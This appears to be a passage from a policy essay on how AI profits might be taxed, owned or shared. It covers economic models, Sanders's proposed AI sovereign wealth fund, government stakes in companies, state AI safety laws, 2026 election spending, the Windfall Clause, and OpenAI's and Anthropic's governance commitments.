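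In the second stage, AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so little of it reaches people. Governments then have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. It rises to about 11 per cent if the capital yields 20 per cent a year and people are less willing to wait for the benefits.

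Their calculations assume constant tax rates, capital that cannot move abroad, and a government able to collect from whoever controls nearly all the wealth. The last assumption matters most for timing. The tax they recommend for the second stage would fall on owners when they are most powerful, and the lobbying models suggest that it would be very hard to pass then. A legislature could enact it earlier at a rate of zero, with an increase triggered by something like a fall in labour's share of income, although the owners might still be able to get it repealed.

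Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, instead look at the early stage, when AI is just beginning to replace people. Their model has three kinds of worker: those AI can replace, such as customer service staff; those who build it, such as engineers; and those who work alongside it, such as doctors and teachers. A single company sells the AI. As the AI improves, wages fall for the first group and rise for the other two.

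A tax on the monopolist's profit cannot at first make up for the lost wages. When AI has only just become cheaper than a worker, the company earns a small margin on small sales, while every worker in the first group takes a small wage cut. In Jackson and Kanik's illustration, profit matches the lost wages only when AI is nearly six times as productive as it was when businesses first found it worth using. Their equations imply that profit covers about 5 per cent of the loss when AI is 10 per cent more productive than at that starting point, and a little over a third when it is twice as productive. Until profit matches the loss, the government has to tax the engineers' higher wages as well to make up the difference.

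The model leaves out the cost of developing AI and assumes that people work just as much however heavily the state taxes them. It also assigns all the rent to the seller of AI, although Nvidia's results show that a supplier is already earning a great deal. Jackson and Kanik accept that in practice the early gains may go to the owners of computing equipment, energy or land, and would tax those gains too. Their result suggests that an early profit tax on the laboratories may not help the first workers who lose out.

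Nayebi asks how productive AI must become before the state's share of AI profits can fund a transfer of 11 per cent of American GDP, or about 12,000 dollars a year for each adult. He assumes that 42 per cent of tasks can be automated, that this share never grows and that no new kinds of work appear. He also assumes that operating costs absorb 60 per cent of AI income and that the state takes 14.5 per cent of the rest, roughly the rate American companies pay in federal tax.

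At these rates the state receives 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income, so his transfer of 11 per cent of GDP would require AI income of 190 per cent of GDP.

| State's share after costs | Size of transfer | AI productivity needed, according to Nayebi | AI income this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 11% of GDP | 5.6 times today's | 190% of GDP |
| 33% | 11% of GDP | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP |
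| 14.5% | 5% of GDP | 3.3 times | 86% of GDP |
| 33% | 5% of GDP | 1.9 times | 38% of GDP |

The first row is impossible, because income from AI cannot exceed GDP. At the present tax rate, no improvement in AI would pay for the transfer, and the threshold of 5.6 is an artifact of the formula. Every row except the last requires most of the country's income to come from AI, and even the last requires a larger share than all capital earns today, which is about a third. This strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion, that the state's share matters as much as the technology. He wants governments to start by requiring companies to report their AI revenue, cloud payments and royalties, while these are still easy to trace.

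### The intelligence curse

All these models assume a government that wants to share the money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine dispute this in an essay series, *the intelligence curse*. They argue that states and companies invest in people because they need people's work and taxes, so once AI supplies both the work and the revenue, the powerful will lose that reason and neglect their citizens, as many oil states do. In an earlier version, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compared human-level AI to coal or oil, because only very rich actors can develop it and a few will control it. He expected the outcome to be settled within one to five years of such AI becoming widely available.

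Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil. Terry Lynn Karl argued that states that depend on the same source of revenue come to resemble one another. Tsui, however, found that oil discoveries did essentially no harm to countries that were already democracies, and Norway, one such country, still runs good schools.

Drago and Laine could reply that Norway needs its people for everything except oil, and that AI would remove this need across the whole economy. Their case therefore depends on AI replacing nearly all work. In Jackson and Kanik's model, many workers remain necessary and their wages rise with output, but this is an assumption of the model, so it cannot settle whether AI will replace them. Korinek and Lockwood's first stage is an intermediate case in which wages matter little but the government still depends on what its citizens spend, so it has some reason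 to care whether they have money.

If the resource curse is real, the most important change over time would be citizens' loss of influence over both companies and the state. A government might bargain very successfully with AI companies and still pass on little of what it won. This affects the design of an early claim, because money paid into the treasury would make the government less dependent on its taxpayers, whereas shares or dividends held by citizens would not. Dividends would also need protection from cuts, since Alaska's governor halved that state's dividend in a single year.

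## The 2025 and 2026 contest over taxing, owning and regulating AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of a bill that would give the American public half the shares in the country's largest AI companies. Two weeks later newspapers reported that OpenAI had offered the government up to 5 per cent of its shares. AI companies and their investors were spending heavily on that year's congressional elections, and several states had passed safety laws that parts of the industry opposed. These events give some early evidence on whether AI companies can already block a public claim.

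### Half of the largest companies

Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent, which companies would pay in shares. It would apply to any company with at least 200 million dollars in yearly sales from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund worth an estimated 7 trillion dollars. Each year the fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value, which is 350 billion dollars or slightly more than 1,000 dollars a person, for direct payments to residents and for services such as health care and housing.

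The payments may be hard to finance. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Nvidia's chips would probably count as computing infrastructure. Even if it paid all of the 28.1 billion dollars it returned to shareholders in its latest quarter as dividends, half of that would bring the fund only about 56 billion dollars a year. If AI companies lost value, the fund and its payments would shrink, although the Treasury would owe nothing. In the summary's account, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not.

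The fund's shares would carry votes. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use them to oppose decisions it thought would harm the public, such as large job cuts. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by giving the public the ability "to stand up and say no". Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that owners will fight these voting rights hardest.

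The bill would also force companies to split off their AI business within 90 days. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that the separated AI company could not share directors with the rest of the old company, lend to it or own part of it. It's hard to see how a company like Google, which uses AI in most of its products, could do this in three months.

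Sanders's tax would come late for companies already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would be an early claim on a start-up, which would owe half of its shares once its sales reached the threshold. The start-up's investors would allow for this from the beginning. Unlike a neutral rent tax, Sanders's tax refunds none of the cost of starting up, so it would probably discourage some new companies. It would also give a company with sales of $190 million a strong reason not to grow.

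Norway argued that the state owned its oil, whereas Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on books, videos and conversations that humanity produced together. This gives the public a moral claim, but authors and artists could say the money is owed to them, not to a fund. The argument also fits Nvidia poorly, because its profit comes from chips.

Another provision, useful even without the tax, would require anyone who bought more than $25 million worth of AI products or services to report the purchase to the tax authority. Because the information would come from customers, the government would avoid the lack of usable accounts that hampered Britain's option to buy its railways.

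Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill.

### Stakes that companies offer and presidents demand

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth from AI. Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for a basic income.

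In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a stake as political pressure on the company grew. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1 to 5 per cent and reports that OpenAI had been discussing it with White House officials for more than a year. If so, OpenAI raised the idea long before Sanders published his bill, though the bill may have made the company more eager to agree.

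President Trump also likes the idea. In June he told reporters that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to the prospect of profit rather than to populism. A 2 per cent stake in a company worth 3 trillion dollars would be worth 60 billion.

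His administration had already bought or negotiated many stakes in other industries. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 deals worth 27.6 billion dollars between January 2025 and July 2026. By 1 December the government held shares in 41 companies, including chipmakers, mining firms and quantum computing companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The 27.6 billion dollar total is large by American standards, but Sanders's fund would be about 250 times as big.

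The best-documented case is the chipmaker Intel, which gave the US government 9.9 per cent of its shares in August 2025. Congress had promised Intel grants for building factories without asking for shares in return. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes documents from a shareholder lawsuit, which show that Intel's board didn't believe it had much choice. According to the board's papers, a government lawyer warned the finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also advised that "rejection will have consequences" and that a friend in the administration could help Intel, for example with customers.

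So a large incumbent can be too weak to refuse a public claim. Intel was an unusually easy target because it was short of money and counting on the grants. As with Norway's threat to Phillips in 1990, the government had power because the company still wanted something from it. Nvidia needs no grants, but Trump has also talked of taking a stake in it, and Primack thinks Trump has a different kind of hold over its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A deal would meet some resistance in Congress, where members of both parties are unhappy with Huang and with the White House.

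The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects to all of these stakes and lists them in its *Government Ownership Dashboard*. Its analyst Tad DeHaven argues, in Leddy's summary, that a government that owns part of an AI company cannot be neutral, because it also buys from the company, taxes it, investigates it and can sue it. This conflict of interest is real, though a government already has a smaller version of it with any company that pays tax. DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, because their funds hold revenue from resources that the state already owned or controlled. That is a good reply to Sanders's use of Alaska as a model, but it does not rule out a tax, since governments tax many things they have never owned.

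DeHaven also notes that no federal sovereign wealth fund exists, although Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, and that a president cannot create one by executive order. The stakes therefore fall short on two of the tests of success. No law specifies how the proceeds should reach the public, and a later administration could sell the shares. The Intel stake has gained value, which Trump often mentions, but Americans have received no dividend from it.

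### Why a company might offer a small share early

A company that offers a 5 per cent stake may believe that the public should share in its success, but the offer may also benefit its owners financially. If the company were worth 1 trillion dollars, the stake would cost them 50 billion, while Sanders's tax would cost them 500 billion. The offer would be worth making if it lowered the chance of the tax by more than 10 percentage points. It also takes no cash, which suits a company that is losing money, and it costs the owners nothing if the company fails.

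The terms of a stake may matter as much as its size. A donated stake can come without votes, and the company helps to write the agreement, as the Australian mining companies did in 2010. The company can also expect friendlier treatment from the government, because a president who boasts about the share price has a reason not to damage it. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this concern about the OpenAI talks. But the financial incentive is fairly weak. If a new safety rule cost the company 10 billion dollars, a government with a 5% stake would lose only 500 million as a shareholder.

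A single company's offer would also protect its rivals, who would pay nothing. OpenAI would therefore do better if the government asked every large AI company for the same percentage, which may explain why it proposed a fund for the whole industry.

A small stake benefits the public if the alternative is no law at all. If the companies in Sanders's estimate each gave 5 per cent instead of 50, the fund would hold 700 billion dollars and could pay each resident about 100 dollars a year. But a small stake leaves the public much worse off if it replaces a larger claim that would otherwise have passed, as may have happened with the voluntary payments from Peru's mines.

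The evidence fits both views of OpenAI's motives. The company's talks with the White House seem to have begun before a tax was a serious threat. But Altman supports a stake that leaves control with the current owners, and Sanders says the industry's ability to spend against its opponents in elections makes it harder to negotiate with its executives.

### Safety laws in the American states

Much of the political fighting so far has concerned safety rules, which cost companies far less than giving up half their shares would. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks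 and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, including a cut in the maximum to 1 million. Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 were about 1 million dollars every 15 minutes. The law requires developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies could already register in November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

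Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the most recent of these laws and the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The industry helped defeat one bill and another was weakened, but states still passed laws.

Companies that dislike state AI laws have asked Congress to override them, which is called federal preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York went ahead with its preparations.

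A federal law that preempted state regulation of AI could, depending on its wording, also bar states from imposing taxes or charges aimed at AI companies. It would then work like a stabilisation clause that covers a whole industry.

### A European law delayed before it applied

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before most of the uses it covers were common. The strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

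In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. A year later, days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the companies got a delay of 16 months for the first group of rules and 12 months for the second.

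Lobbying only partly explains the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and some officials thought it unreasonable to enforce duties not yet defined in detail. But companies had more to gain from a delay than anyone else had to lose, because hardly anyone had yet benefited from the rules, as one would expect from Pierson's argument about laws and their defenders.

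The same amendment added a ban on apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of people, which began to apply in December 2026. Lawmakers were still able to tighten the Act where victims already had a clear complaint, but they relaxed it where the harm was mostly a forecast. A tax on future AI profits would also be based on a forecast until the profits arrive.

### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent 79 million dollars on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). They belong to two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen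 and Ben Horowitz, who gave 25 million dollars each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave 25 million dollars together. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
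|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, primary | $8.1m against Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $0.6m for Flint (Republican) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th district | $0.26m for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.86m for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.27m for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

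Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry can punish a legislator who regulates it. His supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, also supports regulation, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that he campaigned on AI safety. The race may still worry legislators elsewhere who are thinking of sponsoring a bill.

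After the primaries the AI super PACs became much more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent 50.7 million dollars in the primaries, but that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A researcher at the campaign group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over 20 million dollars unspent.

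Polls support the Public Citizen researcher's view. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 per cent of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres where they live. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On the same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Local voters evidently have power over data centres, which cannot move. But people who oppose a data centre next door do not necessarily want the state to own half of Nvidia, and these polls did not cover that question.

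The cryptocurrency industry developed this way of spending. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted the crypto and AI super PACs together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White explains that a crypto group could still advertise a success rate of about 92 per cent because it had backed the favourite in 74 safe races and won them all. It won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Such groups get much of their power from politicians' fear of them, which high success rates help to maintain.

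Groups that favour AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, and Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Many of the industry's candidates would probably have lost anyway, so their losses do not show that the money was useless.

### Whether the industry can already block a public claim

The 2026 results are a weak test of how the industry would fight a tax, because both networks were fighting about safety rules. The industry was divided on those rules, and Anthropic helped fund the other side. A tax on half of each company's shares would give OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and their investors a reason to share the cost of fighting it, like the ten rivals in the theory section's example.

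AI companies have so far spent little compared with what their shareholders could lose. If Sanders's estimate of 7 trillion dollars is right and his bill had only a one per cent chance of becoming law, the expected cost to shareholders would be 70 billion dollars, nearly 900 times what all the AI super PACs spent in the election. At the Australian mining companies' rate of one dollar for every 500 at stake, the industry would spend about 14 billion dollars fighting a serious attempt to pass the bill. This comparison is crude, since the Australian figure covers only two years of a yearly tax and nobody has ever spent so much on a political campaign. Still, it suggests that the industry's modest spending reflects the bill's poor chances more than any limit on what the companies could pay.

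The bill has stalled mainly because Republicans controlled Congress. There is much better evidence that companies can weaken or postpone a law before it applies than that they stopped this bill. They did so with New York's fines and, helped by late standards, with the European duties. Democrats take over Congress in January, but Trump can veto any bill they pass until January 2029, and they are very unlikely to have the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override him. He has said that he wants the public to own part of the AI companies, so a smaller stake without the voting rights Sanders proposes may have a better chance than the bill.

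## Profit caps and other promises AI companies made in advance

Congress is unlikely to pass a heavy tax on AI companies before 2029, but a company can promise to share its profits without any law. A promise made while large profits are still improbable costs the company little. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) is a detailed proposal based on this idea. OpenAI had already capped its investors' profits in 2019, and Anthropic later gave an outside trust power over its board.

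### The Windfall Clause

A company that adopts the clause signs a binding contract to donate part of its profit in any year when that profit exceeds a set fraction of world output. The contract is with a body that distributes the money, for example to people who have lost their jobs to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues measure profit against world output because a sum that is enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

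The schedule of rates is only an illustration. Its example is a company that earns 5 trillion dollars before tax in 2060, when world output would be 268 trillion at 2010 prices.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
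| Total | | $5,000bn | $488bn |

The company gives away about 10 per cent of its profit. Each higher rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so the company always keeps more when it earns more. The 1 per cent band raises little money, but it gives the distributors practice and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding.

In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Nvidia would now owe about 1.9 billion dollars a year. At the pace of its latest quarter it earns about 310 billion a year, and the clause applies to profit above 0.1 per cent of world output, or roughly 120 billion. The 20 per cent rate would start at a profit of about 1.2 trillion, so the clause would take very little of the rent that AI earns today.

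The case for signing early depends on the expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1 per cent chance of reaching the profits in the table by 2060, and that it would then pay 488 billion dollars every year for ever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 is 649 million dollars. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away 414 million dollars that year. By the same formula, the expected cost for a company with an even chance of earning those profits within five years would be about 1.4 trillion dollars.

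The law may also favour early signing. Courts in Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated, allow reasonable corporate donations. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the directors sign. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about 100 million dollars. He later made 5.3 billion dollars from them. By this reasoning, directors who sign when a windfall is close may breach their duty to shareholders, so the companies most likely to earn a windfall are the least likely to sign.

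In return the company gets goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that a government will seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues find a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined, because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

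### Objections to the clause

A company about to earn trillions would have a strong reason to escape the contract. It could book the profit in a subsidiary, but the contract can count the whole group's profits. If it sold its technology to a company that has not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

A sale is harder to prevent if it happens before outsiders recognise what the technology is worth. The company could exchange a promising unit for another firm's shares and give those shares to its own shareholders. The distributor would then have to prove in court that the unit had been likely to earn a windfall. English courts, for example, award nothing for losses they consider too speculative, and they will not normally undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. They also will not order a company to carry out a promise for which it received nothing in return. A company may break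 the contract if it would otherwise have to pay 488 billion a year and has only a modest chance of losing a lawsuit.

Better drafting would help a little. The contract could let a panel of experts value the loss, or it could promise shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company with such profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and legislators.

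Investors may also prefer companies that have not signed. If a project returns 20 per cent before tax, a 25 per cent tax and a 50 per cent donation leave a return of 5 per cent, assuming the company cannot deduct the donation. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the high rates apply only to profits so improbable that they hardly affect decisions today. They also suggest paying the distributor in shares that rank behind those of new investors. But ranking matters mainly when a company is in trouble, and the clause pays out only when the company is extraordinarily successful.

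A contract that exempted new shares altogether would reassure new investors, but a company could then lower its top rate by issuing more shares. If a company has 80 shares under the clause and issues 10 exempt ones, its top rate falls from 50 to 44 per cent. A start-up that sells new shares over many funding rounds could reduce the portion under the clause to 1 per cent, and its top rate to half a per cent.

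Others worry about who would choose the beneficiaries. Profits normally go to shareholders, who include pension funds and ordinary savers. If managers could direct the donations instead, a few chief executives would control vast sums for political and charitable causes. O'Keefe and colleagues want a separate distributor with legal duties and outside review, but accept that companies may want some influence over the spending before they sign. Peru's mining companies kept such influence over their voluntary payments.

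Letting the winning company choose who benefits from its profits could also make companies race harder. An executive who dislikes a rival's politics will be more eager to win if the winner can spend trillions on its favourite causes. The companies could reduce this risk by agreeing on the same beneficiaries before anyone wins.

The clause might also displace a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxing windfalls and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but they doubt that such a tax is politically possible. Yet they also say that signing could benefit companies because governments may be less likely to tax a signatory heavily. If they are right, the public could lose more in tax than it gains in donations.

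### When companies would agree to join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race to build extremely powerful AI. Each company chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The fastest company wins, but the less it spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that destroys everyone's gains. A number from 0 to 1 represents how much a company minds a rival's victory. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as its own, and at 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

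When the companies know each other's abilities, the winner's safety, which is the probability of avoiding disaster, is

safety = L / (e × k), where k = (1 − p) / (1 − pd)

up to a maximum of 1. Here L is the winner's lead over the next company, e is how much the companies mind a rival's victory, p is the share of the prize that the winner has pledged to give away, and d is how much they mind the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as e. Without a clause, p is 0 and k is 1. A larger pledge makes k smaller, so losing hurts less and the companies take fewer risks.

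Suppose the lead is 0.2, the companies rate a rival's victory at 0.5 and they rate the donations at 0.4.

| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Winner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The winner of the race does best by promising to give away 71 per cent of the prize, because this removes the risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining such a pledge in a wide range of cases, and that they will accept less attractive causes for the donated money when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors.

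Bova and colleagues also compare a clause that companies choose before they know who is ahead with one they choose afterwards. Companies often have more reason to join the later clause. The researchers conclude that a company that joined early would not want to leave once it learned its position, though the leader would want to reduce its pledge. They still recommend starting early, because it takes time to persuade every competitor.

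O'Keefe and colleagues, by contrast, expect signing to become harder as the winner emerges. The predictions differ because companies in the model sign to avoid a disaster, while O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the money at stake. Even in the model, a company whose lead is at least 0.5 in this example has nothing to gain by signing, because it can be completely safe without a clause. A company that far ahead is also the most likely to collect the windfall.

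The other assumptions are also demanding. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, there is a single winner, and nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Most importantly, nothing in the model forces the winner to pay after the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same weakness in a bargain between rival states.

No large AI company has signed a Windfall Clause, so the best evidence comes from promises that companies designed for themselves.

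### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit's control to raise money for computing, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so an investment of 10 million dollars could return up to 1 billion. Later investors had lower caps. Anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit.

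The caps became a burden as OpenAI needed more money. In 2023 the press reported that they would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In October 2024 investors put in 6.6 billion dollars on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank later reserved the right to invest much less if the restructuring failed.

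That December OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would give up control. Former employees and charities objected, and Elon Musk, an early donor, was already suing. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the change before a trial. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, mattered most because they can go to court to protect a charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

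Altman still wanted to remove the cap. He argued that it had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong ones. Competition would make enormous returns less likely, but it would also mean that the highest caps rarely applied and cost investors little. His argument is stronger for later investors' lower caps, which a much smaller success could reach.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about 130 billion dollars at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that included a safety committee that can stop the release of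 a model and the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had allowed everyone else a total of 500 billion dollars. If the company paid out 500 billion in all, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps and would receive 130 billion now. If the company paid out 5 trillion, the non-profit would have received 4.5 trillion under the caps and would now receive 1.3 trillion plus whatever the warrant brings. The new terms are better for the non-profit if the total is below about 680 billion and worse if it is above.

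The restructuring gave up much of the public's claim on the largest windfalls, which the cap was meant to capture, in exchange for a safer claim on ordinary success. The foundation would probably have kept less control without the attorneys general, who could intervene only because OpenAI had started as a charity.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce that purpose, but members of the public cannot. In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

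In practice, the trust has not always held that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post published shortly before the filing, counted four of the seven board seats for the trust, one of them empty. The trust had therefore chosen three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

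When Anthropic's shares go on sale, its seven co-founders will gain 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and on the directors whom the trust does not choose. They will hold these votes through a single new share owned by their joint company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The special share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

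The trust's power has no expiry date, but others can change it. Lawyers who helped to design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees. The required majority grows over time because the lawyers expected a greater need for commitment as the technology became more powerful. On Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and the employees, who receive a special class of voting shares, can together overrule the trust. As the company grew more valuable, it protected the trust better against outside investors but left the trust's future largely to insiders.

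The trust chooses directors and has no claim on profits, so Anthropic's financial promises are separate from it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and that Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, so together they hold about 10 per cent of the company and have pledged about 8 per cent. If they keep their pledges, about 13 per cent of Anthropic will go to charitable or public purposes, half of the OpenAI Foundation's share.

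The fund already holds its shares, but the pledges depend on the founders keeping them. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two models for such promises. The Giving Pledge, which many billionaires have signed, is not binding, while the Founders Pledge legally commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed a binding pledge like the Founders Pledge, nobody can make them give the money. The pledges also do not weaken the founders' control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 per cent of his shares and keep his say over the special share. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's expectation that owners give up money more readily than power.

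### Safety promises

Companies have also promised to develop AI carefully. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very powerful AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with its work told *Fortune* that the team had never received close to that amount.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more dangerous models if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop even if its competitors continued, arguing that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones take the lead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Each company's promise now depends partly on what its rivals do,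 much as Bova and colleagues assume that a clause takes effect only when everyone signs.

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow its development on its own. Yet five weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This went beyond what the company had promised, and a company can stop such voluntary steps as easily as it starts them.

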